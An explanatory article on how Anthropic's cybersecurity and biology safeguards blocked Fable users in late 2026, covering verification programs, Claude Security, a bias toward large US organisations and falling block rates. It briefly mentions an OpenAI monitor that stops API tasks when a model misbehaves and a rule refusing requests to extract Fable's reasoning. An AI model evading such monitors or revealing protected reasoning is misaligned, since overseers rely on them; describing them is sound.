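People whose work the safeguards block have three main routes to more help:

- **The Cyber Verification Program** is for security professionals. In September it gave approved users looser safeguards on Opus 5, which Anthropic recommended for work that Fable 5.1 blocks. Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1.
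- **The Life Sciences Verification Program** gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. At the September launch, MacRumors (2026) reported that open enrolment for scientists would follow soon.
- **Claude Security** scans a customer's source code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Mythos 5.1 does the work, but the customer can't use the model for anything else. Every company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it.

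The bank's consultant may still have trouble, because the Cyber Verification Program covers only an organisation's own systems and a consultant is hired to attack other organisations' systems. The bank might have to apply to the program instead. Claude Security wouldn't replace the consultant, since it looks for flaws in code and does not test whether an intruder could get through a network.

A common objection to schemes like these is that they favour large American institutions, and the September arrangements support it. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to the United States, as tbreak pointed out to its readers in the United Arab Emirates. Claude Security requires a business contract. Anthropic's migration guide for developers says Mythos 5.1 is only for approved customers of Project Glasswing, its program for organisations that secure important software, and tells others to contact their account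 team. A university laboratory in Kenya or a volunteer who maintains an open-source library is unlikely to have an account team.

Starting with such customers is practical because an employer can confirm that a scientist works there, keep records and answer for misuse, whereas an individual can offer little more than an identity document and a project description. The limit to the United States probably also reflects the June ban, in which the government objected particularly to foreign access. Anthropic had little reason to risk another dispute over a few early users abroad.

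But a well-known employer is only a rough guide to good intentions. The state weapons programs that Anthropic worries about also employ scientists with impressive credentials, so vetting by reputation might not stop them. It would also exclude a small laboratory near an outbreak, which may have an urgent and harmless reason to study a virus.

The exclusion does less harm in cybersecurity than it might, because the volunteer can search source code with Fable 5.1 without joining a program. Biologists have no comparable exception, though Opus 5's benchmark results suggest that many of them would lose little by using Opus 5 instead. People who need to write exploits or examine binaries have the most to lose, because Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute for Mythos in that work. Acceptance figures by country and size of organisation would show how strong the bias is.

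### From September to December

Customers who left Claude because of blocks might have faced interruptions with OpenAI's models too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Fable 5.1. The Rundown reports that OpenAI had warned that its safeguards could also interrupt long tasks, and that a monitor for misbehaviour by the model could stop tasks on the API.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which further reduced blocks by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these reductions compound with the earlier ones, Fable 5.2 has about 84% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5 had in August (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and about 91% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5 had at launch (1 − 0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic may have measured each step on different kinds of use.

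The list of restricted subjects has barely changed. Anthropic's current help page gives the same restrictions for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models. The rule on requests that try to extract Fable's reasoning has become stricter. An earlier version of the help page said these requests could fall back to Opus, but the current version says that no model will answer them.

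Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A security team using Fable 5.2 should see fewer blocks than in September, though each one may be more noticeable.

In its November announcement, Anthropic said it had recently expanded both verification programs, and it invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. In September, security professionals could only get looser safeguards on weaker models, but they can now seek access to the strongest one. Independent researchers may still find it hard to get access, because the invitation is addressed to organisations.

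As of early December 2026, people who do penetration testing or virology still can't rely on the public version of Fable for that work. They can use Opus or apply for Mythos. Anthropic says it plans to consider ways to open more dual-use cyberdefence and biology research to users, but it has not announced who would qualify or when.
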